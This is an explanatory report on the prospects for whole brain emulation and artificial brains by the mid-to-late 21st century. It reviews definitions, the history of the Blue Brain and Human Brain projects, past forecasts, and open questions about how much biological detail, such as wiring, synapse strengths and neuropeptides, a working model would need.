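# Building artificial brains: whether neuroengineering can deliver them by the mid-to-late 21st century, and what that asks of people now

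## What would count as an artificial brain?

An artificial brain is a system designed to work as a biological brain does, whether in software, special hardware or living tissue. The most fully developed plan for making one is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a faithful model of it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out the roadmap that later surveys still use to measure progress. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Most neuroengineers do something else, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026) uses "neuroengineering" for brain–machine interfaces, such as an artificial retina that feeds camera images to the nerve cells of a blind eye.

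People often mean different things by "artificial brain" when they say whether anyone could build one by the mid-to-late 21st century (roughly 2040 to 2100). A computer model with as many neurons as a human brain already exists. No one has built a model that works as a human brain does, and a copy of one particular person would be harder still.

### Neurons, spikes and wiring

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* gives the standard account for lay readers. Signals arrive at the neuron's dendrites, which are fine branches, and leave along a single longer fibre, the axon. The axon passes its signal to the next cell at a junction called a synapse. There it releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which open channels in the receiving cell. Ions flow through these channels and change the cell's electric charge. If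 the charge reaches a threshold, an electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike, runs down that cell's own axon, and the process repeats at the far end. A single neuron can make thousands or tens of thousands of synapses.

The simplest spiking model of a neuron is the point neuron, which has no shape, adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. In real brains, synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience. This property is called plasticity, and learning depends on it. Neuromodulators, signalling chemicals that act more slowly and for longer than spikes, change how whole groups of neurons respond and underlie states such as sleep and hunger.

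A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses. The best-known example is the map of an adult fruit fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It came from one seven-day-old female, and the version that *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* lists as the most recent contains 139,255 neurons. A connectome records only anatomy, so it leaves out most of what the Stanford Emerging Technology Review says produces behaviour. Besides the wiring, the Review lists the neurotransmitters and receptors at each synapse, the strength of the connections, the electrical properties of the cells, and the way all of these change over time.

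Researchers compare progress across five animals, for which Zanichelli and colleagues give these approximate sizes (the worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre long, whose exact neuron count is 302):

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | not yet known | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
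| Mouse | 70 million | 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | not yet known | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

Brain volumes grow faster than neuron counts. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts its brain at 10,000 times the volume. This makes the mouse brain harder to map than its neuron count suggests, because a microscope has to cover the whole volume.

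The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its constant repetition suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) compared the studies behind it and concluded that the data support only a range, from 61 to 99 billion. The human brain also holds some 84 billion non-neuronal cells, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and most models leave them out. A neuron count alone also does not show what a brain can do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. Of these, 97.5 percent were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that the paper tentatively links to specialised sensing and movement.

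### Simulation and emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), an earlier version of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs but need not reproduce the causes inside it. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary might write new entries that the diarist's friends would take for genuine, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to anything in the diarist's head. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that emulation means "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior in the first place".

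The term "brain simulation" has no settled usage, even within one person's writing. Schons (2025) described large language models as widely successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. A few months later, Schons wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The earlier usage fits the definitions better, because a simulation can have a different architecture.

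Sandberg and Bostrom define the distinction mathematically. They treat a brain as a system whose state x changes by a rule f in response to input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each state of one system is paired with a state of the other. The diary model could pass the output test over some range of inputs, but it would fail the test on F.

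A model of a brain would probably not meet a strict version of either definition. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model no longer matches the original. But real brains work despite their noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated brain would then have to do something the original might well have done, but not exactly what it would have done.

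The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" matters because an emulation doesn't copy everything. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another. It copies the contents of the old machine's memory and the way its processor handles them, but ignores the electronics. Nobody yet knows which parts of a brain a modeller could ignore in the same way, though Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions.

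Emulation is attractive as an engineering project because it might not need a theory of thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete database of the brain's low-level parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough to produce intelligence, even if the builders didn't understand how it arose. But the builders would still need some understanding of brain function, they add, to know which data matter and to tell whether the model was working.

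### The minimum bar

How much biology does a model need before it deserves the name? Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. Such a model must:

- include approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- follow an accurate connectome, down to the synapse;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use point neurons or something more detailed;
- run at the timescale on which neurons spike.

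These conditions exclude any model that generates its connections from statistical rules, however many neurons it has. They also exclude models built from the units of ordinary artificial neural networks, because those units do not spike.

"Whole brain" also needs a numerical threshold, and the survey's two versions set different ones. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* requires 90 percent of the neurons, while the later web version requires at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. This report uses the later definition from here on. It is still fairly lenient, since a model of a human brain could leave out over four billion neurons, about as many as sixty mouse brains contain. The volume condition is useful because, on neuron count alone, a model of only an elephant's cerebellum would qualify as a whole elephant brain.

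A model can meet this standard and still resemble a real brain poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness separately, defining it as how closely the model's predictions match measurements from a real brain. The standard also omits plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model could apparently qualify even if it couldn't learn by changing its synapses, as brains do. Schons prefers a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It adds the full growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in many compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body for the brain to control. He presents this as a working definition, since no official one exists.

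There is no agreed test of faithfulness either. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, argue for a minimum set of standardised tests. The survey's launch post, *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, proposes judging models by how well they predict neural activity, how they behave in a body, and how they respond when an experimenter interferes with them. The last test looks the most demanding. A model can fit recordings of an undisturbed brain for the wrong reasons, and silencing some of the model's neurons is a good way to check whether it does.

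### Recording, mapping and running

The work has three steps. Researchers record activity in living brains, map the structure of dead ones, and use both kinds of data to build and run a model.

Recording shows when neurons fire, how fast and in response to what. Implanted electrodes catch individual spikes to the millisecond, but typically from a few thousand neurons at most. Researchers can also engineer an animal's neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This can record up to about a million cells at once in a mouse, but too slowly to catch every spike. Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal.

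To map the tissue, researchers chemically fix it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It can break one neuron into pieces or fuse two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors. This proofreading takes more labour than any other part of the job.

The model is a large set of equations, one or more for each neuron, with adjustable numbers for properties such as the strength of a synapse or how quickly a cell recovers after firing. According to Schons, even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers. The connectome determines which equations feed into which. Modellers use the recordings to tune the numbers until the digital neurons fire as the real ones did, which works best when the connectome and the recordings come from the same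 animal.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed three main capabilities, which were scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating. They expected the interpretation to yield the model's parameters as well as its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues add recording from living brains as a main capability, but they think that recording every neuron of a mammal's brain will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that relation to infer the missing activity in large ones. For a human brain, the plan therefore still depends on inferring function from anatomy, which Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

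There are conceivable routes besides scanning and modelling. One uses neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work like networks of spiking neurons. In another, researchers train models directly on brain recordings. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, tests how well models predict the future activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish from their past activity. A third route uses brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that biologists grow from stem cells, at present mostly to study disease and test treatments.

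### Size, function and identity

Forecasts of an artificial brain can refer to a model as large as a human brain, one that works like a human brain, or a copy of a particular person. A predicted date for one is of little use in predicting the others.

Size is the easiest criterion to meet. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer. Schons calls even this effort "basic". No human connectome exists, so the team extrapolated all the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the real number. The model has as many neurons as a human brain but fails the minimal criteria on wiring. Although the scan was of one author's brain, the model is not a copy of that person.

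Critics have long complained of a gap between the size of brain simulations and their function. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* praised the Blue Brain project, an attempt to simulate rodent brain tissue, for the realism of its individual neurons but faulted it for lacking a connectome of the cortex to show how to connect them. Neuron counts are still a tempting measure, probably because they can be projected from trends in computing. *A future timeline*, a section of the essay *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, lists how many neurons machines should be able to simulate in real time in each period, along with the behaviours to expect.

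Sandberg and Bostrom call a model that works as a human brain does a species-generic emulation if it shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species and the full capacity to learn. They also describe an easier milestone, a model that produces some recognisable brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A generic human emulation would presumably have a human sort of mind without being anyone in particular. Schons expects the first emulations to be of this kind because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals to get enough.

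Pooling data from different brains helps much less when the goal is to copy one person. Sandberg and Bostrom's individual emulation has to resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other, and to keep most of its memories and skills. They suggest that people who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation. General rules about how neurons behave could still come from other brains, but data on whatever stores the memories would have to come from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom raise the questions of whether such a copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, but set them aside. Schons leaves copies of individuals out of his estimates, so any date he gives for a human brain is for a generic one.

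## What did earlier projects promise, and what did they deliver?

Several people have predicted when an artificial human brain would be built, and some of those dates have passed. The best-known prediction came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne who led two of the largest brain-modelling efforts so far, the Blue Brain Project and the European Union's Human Brain Project. Neither project built a whole mammalian brain. Both produced tools and data, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much these make up for the missed dates.

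### Blue Brain and the ten-year claim

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. In 2009, when the project had simulated only elements of a rat brain, Markram told the TED Global conference that a detailed, functional artificial human brain was possible within ten years, as Fildes reported for the BBC in *Artificial brain ‘10 years away’*. According to *Brains Like Ours?* (2010), a blog post about predictions of machine intelligence, Markram's date of 2019 went far beyond what Blue Brain would predict on its own website, and beyond what some of his colleagues in Lausanne would claim.

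Blue Brain did publish models of parts of the rat brain. Schons mentions one with 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of the number in a rat's brain and one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

Blue Brain's model also lacked a full connectome, as has every large rodent model since, because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to trace connections is only about a cubic millimetre. The model would therefore fall short of a minimal brain emulation on both coverage and wiring.

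### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the EU launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram as founder and director, and promised it €1 billion. It was one of two long-term research programmes, the other on graphene, that the EU hoped would boost European industry. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (Scientific American, 2023), a news feature first published in Nature, gives the fullest account of what followed.

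One of the project's key aims at its launch, developing tools and infrastructure for studying the brain and its diseases, was fairly modest. But Markram said the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which moved his deadline from 2019 to 2023. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* describes simulating the entire brain by 2023 as the project's own goal. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubts that it would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

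In 2014, early in the project, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and language. A network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a protest letter urging the European Commission to reconsider the project's purpose before the second round of funding. They said the project was poorly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. According to Markram, the branches of the project were fighting over funds, and some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

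The EU set up a committee of independent specialists, who recommended that the project define its goals more clearly and bring cognitive neuroscience back into its core. In February 2015 the project's directors also voted to dissolve Markram's executive committee and give its role to a larger board. From 2016 the project ran six technical platforms, for areas such as brain simulation, high-performance computing and neurorobotics. The platforms were rather independent at first. In its last three years the project tried to join them into a single online service called EBRAINS, and by then it was focused more on shared infrastructure than on building a brain.

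The final bill was also well short of the sum announced. The project received €607 million over ten years, of which €406 million came from the EU. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, its closing report, gives the same total and counts partners' contributions in it. (Upworthy Science still has the project receiving about a billion.)

The missing €393 million probably would not have been enough to reach the original goal. Schons estimates that mapping a mouse brain would now cost more than $1,000 per neuron. At that price, the money would have paid for fewer than half a million neurons.

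### What the project left behind

Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, defended its record in the Helmholtz interview *Human Brain Project*. She counted about 3,000 papers and 160 free digital tools that its researchers had developed or improved. The European Commission points to medical results, including better ways to treat people who have lost consciousness and a technology that restores some sight to blind people.

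The project's most widely useful product is probably the Human Brain Atlas, which combines three-dimensional maps of around 200 brain structures and accounts for variation between people. Researchers used it to identify six previously unknown regions of the prefrontal cortex. Others on the project wrote algorithms that build full-scale models of brain regions from microscope images. Their model of CA1, a part of the hippocampus that matters for memory, has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses.

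The strongest example of later work that depends on the project is EPINOV, a clinical trial that began in 2019. Some people with epilepsy need surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures start. The trial tests whether a personalised computer model of the patient's brain can help surgeons find that tissue, and it has recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. Viktor Jirsa, who co-leads the trial, said he could not have done this outside EBRAINS.

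The project calls such a model a "digital twin", a name that could easily mislead. Jirsa's twins combine scans of one person's brain with a mathematical model. The scans don't show individual neurons, so a digital twin is far from an emulation of the patient's brain. It may still improve the surgery, which is its only purpose in the trial.

Critics accept many of these results but object that they do not form a coherent whole. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who was a project member, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who signed the protest letter and left, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, thought the project lacked a list of good questions. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defends large projects that gather data without testing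 a particular hypothesis, especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. He also considers EBRAINS a valuable tool, with a scale and services that similar platforms lack.

Both sides have a point, because they are judging the project against different aims. It delivered a good deal in the way of tools, though nobody has shown that it delivered more than many small laboratories would have with the same money. It failed to simulate a human brain. Even the tools had an uncertain future when the project ended in September 2023. Earlier that year the Commission had turned down an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then reopened the call so that the team could apply again.

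### Eliasmith's fifty-year timetable

Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, set a much longer timeline than Markram. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years, or around 2065. He wanted to work out how brains perform their functions and build those functions into a robot, using networks of simulated spiking neurons, rather than copy a brain neuron by neuron.

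His timetable of neuron counts and behaviours covers both ordinary computers and neuromorphic hardware. It assumes that the number of neurons they can simulate in real time doubles every eighteen months, so that after t years

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/1.5),

which is about a tenfold increase every five years. In 2015 the Neurogrid chip at Stanford could simulate up to a million neurons. If growth had started from there, it would reach the roughly 100 billion neurons that Eliasmith gives for a human brain in about 25 years, around 2040. He expected ordinary computers to need too much power to keep up at an affordable cost, which is why he thought artificial minds would most likely run on neuromorphic hardware.

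Eliasmith's fifty-year prediction can't be checked for decades, but he also made claims about the near future. He reported that several neuromorphic projects expected to run millions or billions of neurons in real time within three to four years, or by about 2019. Neuron count is a weak test of his forecast, because large counts were already possible. IBM had simulated up to 500 billion neurons, more than five times the number in a human brain, just to test a chip design. Real-time speed was harder to achieve. Schons reports that Fudan University's human-sized model used about 14,000 graphics processors and still ran 120 times slower than real time.

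A better test is whether models that perform tasks grew along with the hardware. Eliasmith's laboratory had built Spaun, which he called the world's largest functional brain model. It could perform eight perceptual, motor and cognitive tasks. He wrote that computer speed was the most challenging constraint on such models, and that neuromorphic hardware should soon remove it. The first Spaun, in 2012, had millions of neurons. At the growth rate he assumed, that number would have increased sixteenfold in six years, to more than thirty million.

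The 2018 version of Spaun had about 6 million neurons. It was still the latest version when Eliasmith wrote the essay *Artificial Cognition* for GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science. He had applied the growth rate to hardware, not to Spaun, so this was not strictly a missed target, but it suggests that something besides computer speed was limiting the models.

He also expected too much from funding. In 2015 he thought the Human Brain Project and the American BRAIN Initiative had enough money "to ensure a good measure of success", and he counted on their data to fill gaps in his models. The Human Brain Project eventually received about three-fifths of the sum he cited.

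The biggest advances in behaviour came from statistical machine learning, which he had doubted. In 2015 he thought its critics were probably right that huge amounts of data would not be enough. In the later essay he calls large language models a significant step towards artificial cognition, and expects them and their extensions to pass the Turing test easily within five years. Some of the behaviours in his timetable may therefore arrive on time without an artificial brain.

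Daniela Hill, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, objected to this reasoning from the start in *Future Games* (2015), a published reply to Eliasmith. She wrote out his case as a formal argument. Eliasmith gives reasons to think that brain-like models that work in an artificial agent require both sophisticated technology and biologically inspired hardware. His conclusion needs the reverse, that the technology and hardware are enough to produce such models. This does not follow, because both could be necessary while something else is still missing.

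Hill grants that this reading is harsh, since Eliasmith called his predictions "likely wrong" and may not have meant them as a proof. She suggests that the missing ingredient is a theory of what makes something a mind. She also warned that money doesn't guarantee progress, and the Human Brain Project rather supports that warning.

### The 2017 answers

Two years after Eliasmith's essay, a magazine for engineers asked a group of well-known technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) printed these answers:

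| Respondent | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, Singularity University | By 2029 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, Swiss AI Lab IDSIA | "Soon" |
| Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 emulation roadmap | A small number of decades is credible, with great uncertainty both ways |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | 20 to 50 years |
| Martine Rothblatt, Terasem Movement | In the 21st century |
| Robin Hanson, author of *The Age of Em* | About a century with brain emulation, two to four centuries without |
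| Rodney Brooks, Rethink Robotics | Well over 100 years, "maybe many hundred years" |

The estimates vary widely, partly because people were answering different questions. Marcus estimated when machines would read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Schmidhuber started from the price of computation, which he estimated was falling tenfold every five years, the same rate that Eliasmith assumed for neurons. Brooks rewrote the question to ask when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. He estimated 50 to 100 years for a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog.

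Only Hanson's answer depends on brain emulation. He thought emulation, if achievable, would be the faster way to human-level machines, but still expected it to take about a century. That would put it in the early 2100s, just after the period this report covers. The earlier dates in the table are forecasts of capable computers, which need not work the way a brain does.

### Computing power and missing data

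A ten-year promise is much easier to defend if the main obstacle is shrinking at a known rate. Computing power has improved predictably for decades, so forecasters naturally base their predictions on it. Markram's projects planned to build a brain on a supercomputer, Eliasmith blamed slow computers for the limits of his models, and Schmidhuber inferred "soon" almost directly from the price of computation.

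But a computer can only run a model that somebody has specified. A modeller who doesn't know which neurons connect, or how strongly, has to fill the gaps with guesses based on rules and averages, and a faster computer doesn't improve those guesses.

Small brains are the clearest example, because computers are already powerful enough to simulate them. Schons says that a modern laptop can comfortably run a model the size of an insect's brain, yet he considers no existing brain model fully accurate. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but efforts such as OpenWorm have still not produced a convincing digital worm, so wiring is only part of what is missing. Researchers don't yet have the full wiring of a mouse brain, since the cubic millimetre they have mapped is about 0.2 percent of it.

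Eliasmith partly recognised the problem. He wrote that his approach might lack "simply, knowledge" of how real brains work, and he called the need to solve difficult problems of algorithms and integration perhaps the most fragile part of his prediction. His kind of model doesn't need a complete map, so it may be short of theory as much as data, and no one can predict with much confidence how fast either will grow.

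### What a missed date can show

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer had done it by 1968, but in 1997, 29 years late, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won largely by brute-force computation, without the advance in understanding cognition that Simon and Newell had hoped for.

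A missed ten-year deadline is weak evidence about a date fifty years away. Suppose that in 2013 someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that nobody would ever build an artificial human brain, and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the next ten decades, at 5 percent each. After the first decade passed without success, their estimate for "never" should rise to 50/95, or about 53 percent. Someone who had shared Markram's confidence in success by 2023 would have to change their mind far more.

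Markram made much the same ten-year promise twice, and both times he was a long way off. If O'Leary is right that the ambitious goal helped to win the funding, the public hears a disproportionate number of optimistic dates, because cautious scientists are less likely to end up running a billion-euro project. This is a good reason to discount a new promise from someone who is raising money on it. But Markram would have missed both dates whether emulating a human brain was fifty years away or five hundred, so his failures don't show that the task is impossible.

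Schons argues that circumstances have changed since 2005, when there was not even a computer model of a worm. Researchers now have reconstructed insect brains, much richer data from many organisms and a variety of working prototypes. The earlier projects were weakest in their data, so these improvements in data deserve more weight than another faster supercomputer would. But the only complete brain maps so far come from worms and fruit flies, and about 25 fruit fly brains would fit into the one cubic millimetre of rodent brain that researchers have imaged.

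## How much of a brain has to be measured before a copy could work?

Every forecast of a working brain emulation depends on an answer to this question, and nobody has shown any answer to be right. If a model needs only the wiring and the type of each neuron, most of the remaining work is mapping, and researchers can estimate what that will cost. If it also needs the proteins at each synapse, or the chemicals that drift between cells, today's maps are missing necessary data, and a forecast based on wiring and neuron type alone could be decades too early.

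### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their eleven levels of detail from a list John Fiala presented at a 2007 emulation workshop in Oxford. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract functions, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
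| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8 | How proteins join together into larger complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
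| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A modeller near the top of the table needs little data but a lot of understanding. At level 1, they would have to know how a brain represents what it knows, which nobody understands. Near the bottom, the physics is familiar, but the modeller needs far more computing power and a huge number of simple facts, such as the position of every molecule.

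In an informal poll at the workshop, most people favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, and that a full account of what its cells compute would probably need level 6 or lower.

The workshop's show of hands is weak evidence, since it polled a small invited group almost twenty years ago. It still helps show how demanding the 2025 survey's standard for a minimal brain emulation is. That standard allows point neurons, which puts it at level 4, the least demanding of the levels that most of the workshop favoured. If Fiala was right about level 6, a model could meet the minimal standard and still not work properly.

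### Scale separation

The hope that a brain can be copied without measuring single molecules rests on an idea from physics called scale separation. When the large-scale and small-scale behaviour of a system differ enough in size, energy or speed, the large-scale behaviour can become insensitive to the small-scale details. A computer emulator can ignore the electronics of the chip it copies because the currents vary slightly, but the logic depends only on whether each signal counts as a 0 or a 1. Turbulent fluids have no such gap between scales. Small eddies affect large ones, so predicting the large ones exactly requires modelling the small ones too.

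A brain may absorb small differences, as a chip does, or amplify them, as turbulence does. There is some reason to hope it is like a chip, because spikes are all-or-nothing and many slightly different patterns of charge in a neuron end in the same spike. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so very small disturbances can grow into differences in behaviour. This is a good argument against level 3, where a model may average over many neurons. It is only weak evidence about levels 5 and below, because the disturbance was still the size of a whole cell.

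Sandberg and Bostrom think there might be a level below which an emulation can leave out the details. It might be the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry, or it might be the concentrations of molecules, which could replace tracking each molecule. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

Modelling the brain in too much detail would be almost as bad in practice. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a millionth of a second, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second or longer to open. No one could simulate even a single neuron this way for long enough to learn anything about behaviour.

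The first emulation may also need more detail than later ones, because its builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

### Why wiring alone does not determine activity

A small example shows what a connectome leaves open. Take three point neurons in a ring, with A connected to B, B to C, and C back to A. Time moves in steps. A neuron fires at the next step if

w × s ≥ θ,

where s is 1 if the neuron before it in the ring has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, w is the strength of the synapse between them, and θ is the receiving neuron's threshold. A positive w excites the receiving neuron and a negative w inhibits it. A and B both have a threshold of 1. An experimenter makes A fire once and then leaves the circuit alone.

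| Circuit | A to B | B to C | C to A | Threshold of C | Neurons that fire, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B, C, A, B, C, without end |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | A, B, C, then silence |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | A, B, then silence |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A, B, C, A, B, C, without end |

All four circuits have the same wiring diagram. Circuit 1 keeps a trace of A's firing, a crude kind of memory. Circuit 2 loses the trace because one synapse has the opposite sign, and circuit 3 loses it because one synapse is weak.

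Circuits 1 and 4 have the reverse problem. Their synapses and thresholds differ, but they behave identically, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart just by watching and has to interfere. A direct input of 0.6 to C makes it fire in circuit 4 but not in circuit 1. For the same reason, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends combining recording with optogenetics, in which researchers engineer neurons so that light can switch them on or off.

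The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains 523 million detected synapses. Each has a strength that someone must measure or infer, and synapses also have delays and change with use.

Coarse measurements make the ambiguity worse. The Fudan University team tuned its human-sized model until the brain scans it predicted resembled real ones, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But the scans track blood oxygen, which rises and falls over about ten seconds, and the model divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing nearly two million neurons on average. An enormous number of different models would therefore produce much the same scan.

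### The case for stopping at wiring and cell types

Researchers may be able to infer many of the missing numbers from anatomy. In a study that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls a landmark, Holler and colleagues (2021) combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. If this holds across the brain, the weak connection in circuit 3 would appear in a good map as a small synapse.

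Modellers could infer much of the rest from each neuron's cell type. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends largely on the type of neuron sending the signal. Firing thresholds and patterns also vary with cell type, so modellers could measure a sample of each type and apply the results to other neurons of that type. They may not need much detail about each neuron's shape either. Some models divide a neuron into thousands of compartments, but two to five are probably enough in many situations.

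Brains also appear to tolerate a good deal of error in their wiring. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Both animals still crawl, feed and avoid danger, so these behaviours can't depend on the exact placement of every synapse. Fruit fly models that predict some neural activity mostly from the wiring also suggest that brains tolerate such error.

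The worm evidence is more useful for building a generic brain than for copying an individual's. Worms still behave like worms despite differences in their wiring, but those differences may be what makes one animal behave differently from another.

### The case that chemistry matters too

The best evidence against relying on wiring comes from the worm, the animal whose wiring researchers know best. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. This result comes from an experiment on living animals, so it is stronger evidence than a list of what modellers have left out.

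Many of these extra signals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release and that can act on cells they don't touch. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the number of kinds in the worm at over 300, slightly more than the number of neurons. Some act within seconds and others over hours. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but biologists have sensors to observe only a handful of them in action.

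The problem may be smaller in mammals than in the worm. The worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, and most of its neurons probably don't spike. Mammals use neuropeptides too, but nobody knows how much these contribute to the brain's moment-to-moment processing.

Even if neuropeptides contribute a great deal, a modeller might not have to measure them in every cell. A map of which cell types release each peptide, and which have receptors for it, could be enough. People who agree that chemistry matters can still disagree about how much more to measure, because that depends on what determines a neuron's chemistry. Researchers can work it out once from many animals if it follows from the neuron's type. But if it depends on the cell's own history, they have to measure it in the brain they want to copy, and an ordinary electron microscope image does not show most of it.

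The other candidates raise the same issue to different degrees:

- **Gap junctions** are channels that join two neurons directly and let current pass between them. Existing maps often miss some, but sharper imaging should find them.
- **Glia** are non-neuronal cells that support neurons and may influence their signals. Suthard and colleagues (2024) found that astrocytes, one kind of glia, were active in coordination with neurons when mice recalled a frightening experience. This doesn't show that the mice needed the astrocytes in order to remember.
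- **Molecular states** inside a synapse govern how it changes over hours and days. A model without them might run well for a minute and still be unable to learn as the original did.

The last of these suggests that there may be no single answer. A model that must reproduce ten seconds of swimming needs less biological detail than one that must live for ten years, form new memories and grow old.

### How much activity researchers can record

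Because wiring leaves so much about neurons' activity undetermined, the obvious remedy is to record that activity in every neuron. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the best recordings so far cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. In mice, the most neurons recorded is about a million in the cortex, or a little over 1 percent of the brain.

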